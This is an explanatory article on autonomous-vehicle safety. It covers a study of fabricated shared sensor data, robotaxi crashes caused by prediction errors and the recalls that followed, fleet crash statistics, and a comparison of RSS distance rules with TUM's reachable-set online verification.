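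*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) concerns vehicles that share sensor data. In a driving simulator, false data made a car in the next lane appear to be in the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked in 9 of 12 runs, although the road ahead was clear, and lost 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In a second test, false data made a stopped vehicle that was partly blocking the lane appear to be outside it. The ego vehicle braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and in the worst one it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The researchers' detector recognised the attack in all 22 runs.

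Attackers choose the most harmful errors, so these rates do not measure how often sensors fail in ordinary traffic. They do show that one wrong position can cause either a false alarm or a miss. A safety envelope that used the same position would have no independent way to correct it.

The table sets out the harm that remains after each type of error in the motorway example.

| Error | Position of the other vehicle | What the envelope does | Remaining harm |
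|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cut-in | Exactly alongside | Raises the alarm 1.4 s before contact; braking gains 2.5 m | Side collision unless the other driver corrects or the ego vehicle has room to steer away |
| Missed cut-in | At least 2 m further ahead | Requires the same braking, which is just enough | Hard braking and a short gap to the car in front |
| Correct warning, too late | Alongside and already drifting | Adds hard braking to the planner's gentle braking | Side collision if the total gain is under 4.5 m |
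| False alarm, ego vehicle brakes | Stays in its lane; another car follows the ego vehicle | Sets no limit on ordinary braking | Discomfort, delay and possibly a rear-end collision |
| False alarm, ego vehicle swerves | Stays in its lane; another car is on the far side | Stops the sideways movement | A near miss, or a collision if the car on the far side drifts |
| Wrong yielding prediction, checked by the envelope | 40 m behind in the target lane | Blocks the lane change until the distance is safe | Delay or a missed exit |
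| Wrong yielding prediction, replacing the assumption | 40 m behind in the target lane | Permits the lane change | Rear-end collision if the ego vehicle then has to brake hard |
| Shared tracking error | Alongside, but measured as further away and drifting more slowly | Raises the alarm 0.3 s before contact | Side collision with no braking beforehand |

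## Road collisions that followed wrong predictions

Test cars and robotaxis have crashed on public roads after errors like those in the motorway example, such as expecting another driver to yield or swerving to avoid a conflict that never happened. Most of the details below come from recall reports that manufacturers write and file with NHTSA. These reports draw on inside knowledge of the software's mistake, but they also present the company's case. None of them specifies whether the prediction came from a learned model or hand-written rules.

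### The bus that did not yield

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit the side of a public bus in Mountain View, California. The car, a Lexus SUV with a test driver on board, was in a right-hand lane wide enough for two lines of traffic. It had moved to the kerb side to turn right, then stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. After a few cars passed, it began to angle back towards the middle of the lane at about 2 mph (3 km/h) as the bus approached from behind at about 15 mph (24 km/h). According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), written when the company was still a Google project, the car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield "because we were ahead of it".

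The bus kept going, and the car's front left corner struck the right side of the bus. Pritchard (2016), in *Google self-driving car strikes bus on California street*, reported that the bus driver and all 15 passengers were unhurt. The test driver, who had made the same prediction as the software, did not intervene. According to Google's accident report, quoted by Crowe (2016) in *Watch Google’s Self-Driving Car Hit a Bus*, the test driver saw the bus in the mirror about three seconds before contact and believed it would stop or slow down.

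RSS appeared a year later. Its following-distance formula gives the gap the car should have had behind it before moving into the path of the bus. The table uses a response time of one second for the bus, acceleration of 2 m/s² during that second, and braking of 4 m/s² by the bus and 8 m/s² by the car.

| Part of the distance | Bus at 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | Bus at 5 mph (2.2 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 6.7 m | 2.2 m |
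| Extra travel from accelerating | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Braking to a stop | 9.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Less the car's stopping distance | −0.05 m | −0.05 m |
| Safe distance (from unrounded values) | 17.1 m | 5.4 m |

If the bus held its speed, it covered about 20 metres in the last three seconds before contact. At contact, it was level with the front of the car, which was nearly 5 metres long. The bus was therefore at most about 15 metres behind the car's rear bumper when the test driver saw it, and RSS with these values would not have allowed the car to move into the bus's path. The 5 mph column shows that the car could have pulled out with a much smaller gap if the bus had slowed down.

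The result depends on the values chosen. With a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², as in the earlier car-following example, the safe distance at 15 mph is only 8.5 metres, so the car could have started to move.

Both vehicles were in the same lane, but RSS defines danger by the gaps between vehicles. A rule based on lanes alone would have required the bus, as the rear vehicle, to keep its distance, which is close to the reasoning behind the car's prediction. Under RSS, the situation was not dangerous while the car stayed near the kerb, because the bus had room to pass. The car then closed the lateral gap. If it was moving sideways at 0.5 m/s, the lateral formula requires a gap of 1.1 metres, assuming a one-second response and the sideways limits from the motorway example. The car would have reached that limit about 2.3 seconds before contact, with the bus at most 8 metres behind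 it. The longitudinal and lateral distances were then both unsafe, and the lateral distance had become unsafe last, so the car had to stop moving sideways.

With the half-second response, the same thing happens about 1.3 seconds before contact, when the bus was less than 3 metres behind. An independent distance check would probably have prevented the collision with either set of values. Braking would also have caused little disruption, because a car moving at 2 mph can stop almost at once.

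Google reported that its engineers reviewed thousands of variations of the incident in simulation, then adjusted the software to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield less often than smaller ones. This helps with buses, but the car could still pull out in front of a van or taxi whose driver unexpectedly does not yield.

### The bus that slowed down

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, ran into the back of a bus in San Francisco. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), Cruise explains that its software detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car. As the bus entered the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward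 and pull the rear section along, even though the bus was slowing down.

The car braked too late and, according to The Robot Report, hit the bus at about 10 mph (16 km/h). Cruise does not give the car's speed before braking. If it was travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) and braked at 6 m/s², and the bus had almost stopped, braking 0.2 seconds sooner would have avoided contact.

An independent check of the following distance would have had a good chance of providing those 0.2 seconds. RSS needs only the position and speed of the back of the bus, and it allows for sudden braking. With the braking values from the earlier example, it requires 8 metres between two vehicles travelling at 20 mph. If the bus pulled out closer than that, the car should have started to widen the gap before the bus slowed.

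This works only if the check uses the measured speed of the rear section. Cruise writes that its software wrongly determined that the bus "was continuing to move forward". The error may have affected only the forecast, or also the estimate of the bus's current speed. If the speed estimate was wrong, a safety envelope using it would have had the same error, as with the shared tracking error in the previous section.

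Cruise traced the fault to a software release from 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and updated all 300 vehicles within two days afterwards. Mobileye's argument that a fleet's test miles lose their value after a software change applies here, because miles driven before the January release could not have revealed the fault.

### The pickup towed at an angle

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane to its right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that travel lane touched the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the pickup in the same way. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody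 was hurt.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. A towed vehicle normally follows the one pulling it, but the pickup's rearmost wheels were turned sharply, so it stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo does not describe the path its software predicted. It updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024.

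A distance check could have helped here if it had used the pickup's actual outline. If the pickup was 5.8 metres long, 2 metres wide and turned 30° from the direction of the road, it would have taken up 4.6 metres of the road's width, more than a normal lane. Measuring the distance to its nearest corner would have kept the cars back, however the software expected the pickup to move, but a check that treated it as a 2-metre-wide vehicle lined up behind the tow truck would have shown the lane as clear.

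In 2025, Waymo described its system as including an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory. The recall report does not mention such a layer, so it does not show whether one was running in 2023 or why it might have failed.

The second collision also illustrates a risk specific to fleets. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they approach the same odd vehicle, whereas human drivers may judge it differently. A software repair also reaches the whole fleet.

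### Evasive moves into a collision

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was turning left across oncoming traffic. Another car was approaching at about 40 mph (64 km/h) in a lane for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph (40 km/h). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise writes that its software predicted the other car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner therefore braked hard to avoid a collision. The other car instead left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

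Shepardson (2022) reported in *GM startup Cruise recalls and revises self-driving software after crash* that the crash injured two people. The police put most of the blame on the other driver, who was speeding and ignored the lane markings. Cruise pointed out that its cars had made more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind with only one such incident.

The reflexive planner had the same task as a safety envelope, but it acted on a single predicted path. It chose a response that was safe if the other car turned but unsafe if that car went straight. A simple distance check that could only brake might have done no better at that point, because stopping in the junction left the Cruise car in the other car's path.

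The check would have been more useful before the turn. In four seconds, a car travels 45 metres at 25 mph and 72 metres at 40 mph. If the turn takes four seconds, a car approaching at 40 mph must be at least 72 metres away when the turn begins, whichever lane it is in. Cruise does not report how far away the other car was at that point, so it is unclear from its account whether this rule would have delayed the turn.

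Cruise stopped making such turns after the crash and restricted its cars to a smaller area. On 6 July, it released new software with better predictions for this kind of situation to all 80 vehicles, and it gradually reintroduced the turns.

In Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi from Amazon-owned Zoox steered into a car that had been coming out of a driveway at right angles to the road and had stopped to let it pass. According to Zoox's account, reported by Shepardson, the robotaxi predicted that the car would continue forward, so it slowed down and steered right. The car stopped in the shoulder lane, and the robotaxi braked hard but hit it. No one was injured.

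Zoox's descriptions of the other car differ. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, the company said the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) says the defect arises when a vehicle edges out of a driveway and then stops. Zoox writes that the software could then make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would enter the lane. Edging forward is weaker evidence than a quick approach that a driver intends to pull out, since drivers often edge forward to get a better view.

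Steering right was the worst part of the robotaxi's response. The car stopped before reaching the robotaxi's lane, so the robotaxi would apparently have passed it by driving straight. Steering right made sense only if the car was about to move out of the way.

An independent distance check would probably have rejected that move. A car coming out of a driveway has almost no speed along the road, whether it continues or stops. At 40 mph, with a half-second response and braking at 6 m/s², RSS requires a gap of 39 metres behind a vehicle with no forward speed. If the robotaxi was closer than that, it could not move sideways into line with the car without making the situation dangerous. The same rule would prevent the robotaxi from passing behind a car that really was crossing, so it would have to brake instead.

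RSS's naive prediction might have helped too. It assumes that a car edging out at 2 m/s and slowing at 1 m/s² will stop after another 2 metres. But if the driver had not yet begun to brake, this prediction would have been as wrong as Zoox's.

Zoox's simulations showed that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. At lower speeds, the robotaxi has more time to correct a wrong prediction. At 25 mph, the 39-metre distance falls to 18 metres. Two days after the crash, before correcting the software, Zoox resumed driverless operation in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph. This temporary limit worked like a crude safety envelope because it reduced the harm from a wrong prediction without improving the predictor. Updated software reached all 270 vehicles by 17 April.

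### Hard braking in front of motorcycles

Zoox had already had two crashes in which one of its test vehicles braked unnecessarily hard and a motorcycle hit it from behind. Both vehicles were driving themselves with a safety driver on board. In a chronology that NHTSA published, Zoox describes the events as follows:

- In Las Vegas on 24 April 2024, the vehicle braked for a cyclist next to it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake.
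- In San Francisco on 28 April 2024, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up quickly behind the vehicle and crossed from its left side to its right. The software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked.

Only the San Francisco account mentions a wrong prediction. In Las Vegas, the software may have predicted that the cyclist would swerve, or it may have applied an overly cautious distance rule. Both motorcyclists were injured, according to Shepardson's later report on Zoox.

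A check that rejects unsafe plans would not have intervened in either case, because braking is the response these checks rely on. RSS also does not prohibit such braking, as in the motorway example.

Distance rules could still help if the planner braked hard only when they required it. RSS requires no braking for a cyclist alongside while the lateral gap is safe, and it never requires a vehicle to brake because another is approaching from behind. Zoox does not report the distances, so it is unclear whether the cyclist in Las Vegas was close enough to justify hard braking under such a rule.

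Zoox told NHTSA that neither problem was a safety defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes minor. It filed a recall in March 2025 because of the agency's position, months after updating the software. It had recorded no cases since 28 April 2024.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes Cruise's 2024 recall for a related problem, unexpected braking. The recall covers cases in which a car responded wrongly to a perceived risk ahead while another road user followed closely, and cases in which a close follower made the car's sensors less precise. In the second kind of case, the follower could contribute to the false alarm and then be endangered by the resulting braking.

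### Lane changes into vehicles alongside

In August 2026, Avride, which operates automated cars on Uber's ride-hailing service in Dallas, recalled the software in all 223 of its vehicles because they could move into a neighbouring lane without leaving enough room for vehicles there. An employee sat in the driver's seat of each car to supervise it.

NHTSA had opened an investigation on 6 May after reviewing videos of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. The *ODI Resume* (NHTSA, 2026) that opened the investigation describes cars changing lanes directly into vehicles beside them, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency thought the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness". One person reported a minor injury. Avride's recall report gives a total of 21 incidents. The company responded that most of the crashes happened at low speed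 and that other road users had set off many of them (Carrier Management, 2026).

*NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Platform Aeronaut's copy of a report that Avride filed, describes a February 2026 crash that NHTSA listed. An Avride car in slow traffic began to move left at 2 mph into a lane where a pickup truck was passing. The pickup was already mostly past when the car's front left corner hit its right rear. Platform Aeronaut also reproduces two other crash reports. In one, an Avride car moving right struck the rear left side of a heavy truck that was driving straight. In the other, an Avride car moved left to get around a stationary work truck and hit a pickup in the next lane.

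In all three collisions, the other vehicle was driving straight in its own lane, so the Avride car didn't need to anticipate an unusual manoeuvre. The contact with the rear corners of two of the vehicles would fit either a planner that expected them to be clear by the time it moved over or an error in measuring their length or position. Avride does not mention a predictor. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), it attributes the problem to the software's ability to carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence".

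An independent distance check would have addressed these crashes if the cars had measured their neighbours' positions correctly. RSS requires a safe lateral gap between vehicles side by side, so a car that moves over until it touches its neighbour breaks that rule before contact. *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, also defines the defect partly as a failure to maintain a safe distance.

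Avride's remedy resembles a safety envelope. Software updates released between January and March 2026 limited the cars' sideways movements, restricted which lanes they could enter and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. Deployment was complete on 27 April. Avride does not explain how the software identifies conflicts. If it does so by predicting where nearby vehicles will go, the restriction on lane changes still depends on a prediction.

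The human supervisors could not reliably replace such a check. Avride says the sideways movements could begin so suddenly that the person in the driver's seat had too little time to correct them. In July, the company began adding a collision warning for supervisors.

In Dallas in May 2026, after the main updates, an Avride car did stop its lane change, but a collision still occurred behind it. According to the crash report copied by Platform Aeronaut, the Avride car had started moving left after a traffic light turned green. The car behind it also moved left and tried to overtake. The Avride car detected it and braked, and so did the overtaking car. This prevented a collision between the two cars, but a box truck following the overtaking car could not stop in time and hit it from behind. Nobody was hurt, and the Avride car was not hit.

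### Crash rates for whole fleets

These incidents show how prediction errors cause collisions, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Companies and regulators selected them because something had gone wrong, and most of the recall reports do not give the number of miles driven without such an error. Fleet crash rates provide some context, though they include crashes from all causes.

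*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the nonprofit Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives the best independent figures. It compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities between 2021 and 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and in 81% fewer injury crashes. The rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, it was 4% higher.

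Comparing automated vehicles with human drivers required considerable judgement because automated-vehicle companies had to report even minor scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. Researchers examined 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that only 22% were serious enough for a typical driver to have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of these, compared with about 200 expected at the human rate. The difference is much too large to be due to chance, but a different threshold for "serious enough" would change the percentage.

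Waymo's own analysis covers a longer distance, 271 million miles. The company estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply roughly 1,030 injury crashes for human drivers and about 185 for Waymo's cars. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, considers the results promising but advises caution about the method.

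Figures like these can leave out prediction errors. The two collisions with the towed pickup, for example, injured nobody, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. The rates also apply to complete vehicles, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the improvement comes from better predictions, from distance checks or from eliminating driver fatigue and drunkenness.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from the IIHS study that the automated cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. Frequent hard braking for false alarms would probably lead to more collisions from behind, so the lower rate suggests that when Waymo's cars brake for false alarms, they do so rarely or mildly enough for following drivers to cope.

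That conclusion applies only to Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The other companies do not, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates, and Zoox's two motorcycle crashes cannot be converted to a rate per mile.

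## Online verification with reachable sets and fail-safe trajectories

When a Cruise robotaxi turned left across traffic in June 2022, its software braked for the one path it had predicted for an oncoming car, and the driver took another. A check that covers every path the driver may legally take does not need to predict which one the driver will choose. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich (TUM), presents such a check. While the ego vehicle drives, software computes everywhere that surrounding road users could legally reach in the next few seconds. The vehicle may follow a new plan only if it still has a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all of those areas. Pek's *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020) describes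 the method in detail.

"Online" means the software verifies each plan during the drive, for the traffic actually present. The approach goes back at least to *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014), which describes test drives of it at Carnegie Mellon University. A plan counted as safe only if the space the automated vehicle might occupy never overlapped the space others might occupy at the same time. Pek objects that existing online checks could reject a plan and leave the vehicle without a safe one. The Munich method therefore prepares an alternative in advance.

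### Legal safety

A vehicle has legal safety if it never causes a collision when other road users obey traffic rules. It may still be in a crash, since another driver can hit it from behind.

*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* (Koschi, 2021) compares this definition with others. Passive safety, a standard from mobile robotics, requires only that the ego vehicle be at rest when a collision happens. That suits a slow robot in a corridor, but on a road it would allow a car to stop abruptly in front of a lorry that has no room to brake.

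If an ego vehicle allowed for every physically possible motion of other vehicles, it could never pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road. Koschi therefore uses traffic rules to limit the motions it must expect. The rules exclude a swerve into oncoming traffic, but emergency braking, full acceleration and quick lane changes can all be legal, so the ego vehicle must be ready for them.

### Reachable sets and traffic rules

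The reachable set of a neighbour contains every position it could occupy at a given time. To compute it quickly, the software treats the neighbour as a point that can accelerate in any direction up to a limit a_max. If the point starts at position p₀ with velocity v₀, then after t seconds it must be inside a circle centred on p₀ + v₀·t, with radius:

r(t) = ½·a_max·t²

With an acceleration limit of 8 m/s², the circle's radius is 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three. A real car has to turn before it can move sideways, so the circle includes places it could not reach. This error is safe because the circle still includes everywhere that a car within the limit could reach. The software also enlarges the set to cover the car's dimensions and any error in its measured position and speed.

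Traffic rules then remove parts of the set. Pek formalised articles of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which 78 countries have adopted:

| Rule | What it removes from the reachable set |
|---|---|
| No reversing in a lane | Positions that a car could reach only by driving backwards |
| Speed limit, plus a margin for ordinary speeding | Positions too far ahead |
| Lane changes only into lanes with the same direction of travel | Oncoming lanes and areas off the road |
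| Safe distance from the ego vehicle | Tailgating, and merging too close in front |
| No endangering a vehicle that is overtaking | Speeding up while the ego vehicle passes |
| Pedestrians cross roughly at right angles | Long diagonal walks across the road |

When a road user breaks a rule, the software stops applying that rule to them, so their reachable set grows. The oncoming car in the Cruise collision was travelling at 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. The road tests with a BMW in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2021) allowed for 20% speeding, which would have been 30 mph on that road. A verifier that measured 40 mph would have dropped the speed rule for that car and allowed for it reaching the junction sooner.

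The software can also drop a traffic rule before anyone breaks it. In one of Pek's test scenes, a pedestrian walks along the pavement looking at his phone. It would be illegal for him to step out in front of traffic, but the verifier removes that rule because he might. Pek leaves this decision to a separate predictive module. A learned predictor could safely do this job because it could only add to the reachable set. A false alarm would slow the ego vehicle down, and a miss would leave the ordinary legal set in place.

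Likewise, forgetting to program a rule only makes the set larger than it needs to be. Koschi extends the method to road users the sensors cannot see by placing phantom vehicles and pedestrians wherever the view is blocked and someone could emerge.

### One planning cycle

The planner proposes an intended trajectory, typically about ten seconds long, based on the most likely movements of other road users. The verifier checks only the beginning of this trajectory, because over ten seconds the reachable sets would spread across most of the road and hardly any complete plan would pass.

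The verifier searches for the latest point on the intended trajectory from which an escape is still guaranteed. From there it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which brakes or swerves without entering any reachable set. In the BMW tests, the fail-safe trajectory lasted five seconds. The verifier then stores the checked first part of the intended trajectory together with the fail-safe trajectory, and the ego vehicle may begin to follow them.

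Pek also requires the fail-safe trajectory to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely, because otherwise it could end just before an unavoidable crash. The vehicle might be stopped where stopping is permitted, which excludes the middle of a junction, or following another car at a safe distance. This safe distance is the RSS following distance without the allowance for accelerating during the response time. In the earlier car-following example, with the ego vehicle braking at 6 m/s², it is 51 metres instead of 56.

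A vehicle that can swerve may come closer. Moving sideways by a distance y at a constant acceleration a_lat, after a reaction time δ, takes:

t_swerve = δ + √(2y/a_lat)

The required gap is the distance the ego vehicle covers in that time, less the distance the braking car in front covers. In the example, a 3.5-metre move at 4 m/s² requires a gap of 22 metres. De Iaco and colleagues found a similar advantage when they added swerving to RSS, but they had to assume that the neighbouring lane would stay free. The Munich verifier checks this assumption and accepts a swerve only if no other road user could legally move into the space.

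In the next cycle, the planner proposes a new trajectory. If the verifier can attach a fail-safe trajectory to it in time, the new pair replaces the old one in memory. If the check fails, or a computer fault prevents a new plan from arriving, the ego vehicle continues along the stored trajectory and switches to its fail-safe trajectory at the branching point. It returns to normal driving as soon as a later plan passes the check.

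### The induction proof and its premises

The safety argument is by induction. At the start, the ego vehicle is standing in a safe place, and its first fail-safe trajectory is to stay there. Suppose it has a verified trajectory in cycle k. If the plan for cycle k + 1 passes the check, the vehicle has a new verified trajectory. Otherwise, it keeps the old one, which is still valid because the earlier reachable sets contained everything other road users could legally do in the meantime. The vehicle is therefore safe in cycle k + 1 in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to every later cycle.

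This proof holds regardless of how accurate the planner's forecast is. It assumes that other road users stay within the formalised rules and limits and that the map is correct. It also assumes that the sensors detect every relevant road user, with errors no larger than stated, and that the ego vehicle follows its planned path to within a known margin.

Some of these assumptions are hard to meet. For the BMW tests, Pek and Althoff assumed that other vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 5 m/s², although cars on dry roads can brake harder. A car braking from 50 km/h at 8 m/s² stops in 7 metres less than it would at that limit. RSS has the same problem with its assumed braking values.

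Dropping the assumption that a neighbouring vehicle will obey a rule corrects the next prediction but not the stored fail-safe trajectory, which the verifier approved under that assumption. If the neighbour breaks the rule so abruptly that no new plan passes verification, the ego vehicle has only that trajectory left. Pek says the vehicle then tries to reduce the severity of the collision, and the proof can establish only that someone else broke the law.

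### An adjacent vehicle's possible lane change

The following calculation applies the verification cycle to a possible lane change, using invented values. The ego vehicle and a vehicle 40 metres ahead in the left lane are both travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The ego vehicle reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². Other cars brake at up to 8 m/s², and there is no free lane to swerve into.

The predictor outputs "keep lane" for the adjacent vehicle, so the planner proposes to hold 25 m/s for ten seconds. The verifier does not use this forecast. At these speeds the safe distance is 25.5 metres, so the adjacent vehicle could legally move over, and its reachable set extends into the ego vehicle's lane. In the worst case it moves over, brakes at once and stops 79.1 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's current position. The ego vehicle needs 64.6 metres to react and stop, so it can hold its speed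 for another 14.5 metres, or 0.58 seconds, before it must begin its response. The verifier approves those 0.58 seconds of the plan and attaches a braking trajectory.

A tenth of a second later, the adjacent vehicle is still in its lane at the same speed. The verifier repeats the calculation, approves a new 0.58-second segment and replaces the stored fail-safe trajectory. As long as this continues, the ego vehicle does not brake. If the predictor misses a cut-in and the adjacent vehicle brakes as hard as the model allows, the verifier cannot approve a plan that delays braking any further. The ego vehicle then follows the stored trajectory, braking hard and stopping just behind the other vehicle without a collision.

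If the verifier had used the same forecast, it would have treated the ego vehicle's lane as empty and prepared no fail-safe trajectory. The forecast still helps the planner, because a correct warning would let the ego vehicle slow down early and avoid the hard stop. A planner that treated every possible lane change as certain would slow down for most of the cars it passed.

*SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a large language model makes driving decisions, first removes every ego-vehicle state that would collide with the reachable set of the car in front. It then removes states that would be too close to that car's most likely path. The forecast of the most likely path can therefore make the vehicle more cautious but cannot restore a state that the reachable set has ruled out.

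The example ends differently if the adjacent vehicle is only 15 metres ahead. Merging at that distance is illegal, so the safe-distance rule removes the ego vehicle's lane from the reachable set, and the verifier does not account for a cut-in. If the driver cuts in anyway and brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits the car at a closing speed of about 30 km/h, even if it starts its response at the same moment. If its brakes were as strong as the other car's, it would stop 2.5 metres behind it. The guarantee also excludes a neighbour that swerves in from directly alongside, so this method, like RSS, does not cover the most careless cut-ins.

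The gap comes from assuming that other vehicles obey the safe-distance rule. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, presents an earlier version of the method and does not list this rule among its assumptions. In its motorway simulation, the ego vehicle drives at 23 m/s, and a car in another lane is 3 m/s slower and less than 8 metres ahead. The verifier allows for that car moving into the ego vehicle's lane, and the fail-safe trajectory takes the ego vehicle onto the hard shoulder. Leaving the rule out protects against close cut-ins only where the ego vehicle has room to escape. With cars on both sides, it would often have no verifiable plan.

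### Tests on recorded traffic and with a real car

Pek tested the method on three urban scenes recorded around Munich. In the first, the ego vehicle's planned route turns left across oncoming cars and a cycle lane. For about three seconds the verifier cannot rule out a collision inside the junction, so the fail-safe trajectory stops the vehicle before it enters. Once a cyclist has passed, the verifier accepts the turn.

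In the second scene, the ego vehicle changes lanes in dense traffic, in front of a car approaching from behind. That car may legally speed up, so the fail-safe trajectory leads back into the original lane, where the driver behind must keep a safe distance. Because it can return, the ego vehicle can begin the manoeuvre before it is clear whether the approaching driver will leave room. There is still enough room 0.6 seconds later, and the ego vehicle completes the change without using a fail-safe trajectory. In the third scene, the pedestrian with the phone steps into the road, and the fail-safe trajectory slows the vehicle in time.

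Pek ran the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners, one of which ignored all other traffic. Even with that planner, the vehicle executed only verified trajectories and hit nobody. The ride was rougher, with braking of up to 6 m/s² at the junction. In the pedestrian scene, the vehicle averaged 6.36 m/s with that planner and 6.09 m/s with the first of the ordinary planners. However, the scenes were recordings, so the other road users could not react to the ego vehicle.

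Tests of a planner trained by reinforcement learning gave a similar result on a simulated motorway. The planner had no collisions in ten runs of about eight minutes each with the safety check on, but crashed in nine of the ten with it off. It had trained with the check on, so it had never needed to learn to avoid collisions, and the nine crashes therefore overstate the danger of learned planners in general.

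Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, all without a collision. In one, they used a planner designed to produce random speeds and weaving while the car headed for a foam dummy vehicle, and the fail-safe trajectory stopped the car just in front of it. In another, a simulated car about 45 metres ahead cut in and braked hard. The BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of 4.1 m/s², a manoeuvre it could start slightly later than braking.

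To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary driving, they recorded four afternoon drives by a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich and ran the checks afterwards. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, or 1.64%. They examined each failure by hand:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Intervention justified? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
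| Measurements of the surroundings were too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| A pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| The model lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| The solver failed to find an existing escape | 14 | No |
| A vehicle drove off the mapped area | 7 | No |

The researchers counted slightly more than half of the interventions as unnecessary. The drives took 23 minutes on average, so the 54 unnecessary interventions amount to roughly 12 seconds of driving. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. None of them took place on the road, so it is unknown how the drivers behind would have coped.

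Predicting the motion of other road users took 20.1 milliseconds on average, and planning the fail-safe trajectory took 16.1 milliseconds, on a desktop processor running well below its normal speed. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the simplified motion models make this speed possible, and the software looks three to six seconds ahead.

In a separate study, 31 people in a driving simulator rated an adaptive cruise control system, which keeps a set speed or following distance, with and without the verifier. According to Pek, the results suggest that passengers felt significantly safer and more comfortable with it. However, the verified system had an advantage because it received information about cars that were cutting in, while the ordinary system ignored those cars.

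### Comparison with RSS

| | RSS | Set-based verification |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Gaps along and across the lane, for one pair of vehicles at a time | Areas on a map, for all road users together |
| Result of the check | Limits on the ego vehicle's acceleration | A complete path that ends in a safe state |
| When the ego vehicle must act | Once both gaps are too short | At the last point from which an escape is guaranteed |
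| Computing cost | A few sums for each neighbour | About 36 milliseconds per check, plus a detailed map |

The map-based geometry helps most at junctions and around pedestrians, where there may be no shared lane along which to measure a gap. In the left-turn scene, the verifier only had to check whether the ego vehicle could clear the junction before anyone else could legally enter it. This approach requires more software, so more can go wrong. A solver error causes needless braking but does not endanger the vehicle, because the stored fail-safe trajectory remains available.

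Neither RSS nor the Munich verifier is always more cautious. The Munich formula requires a slightly shorter following distance, and a free lane can shorten it much further. Intervening at the last moment makes interventions rarer but leaves less time for gentle braking. With the safe-distance rule in force, the two methods treat a cut-in from ahead almost alike. Both require the merging vehicle to leave enough room and the ego vehicle to be able to brake if it does. They differ more once a driver has cut in too close. On a literal reading, RSS gives that driver time to respond before the ego vehicle must evade, whereas the verifier stops assuming that the driver will obey the broken rule and switches to its fail-safe trajectory once no new plan passes verification.

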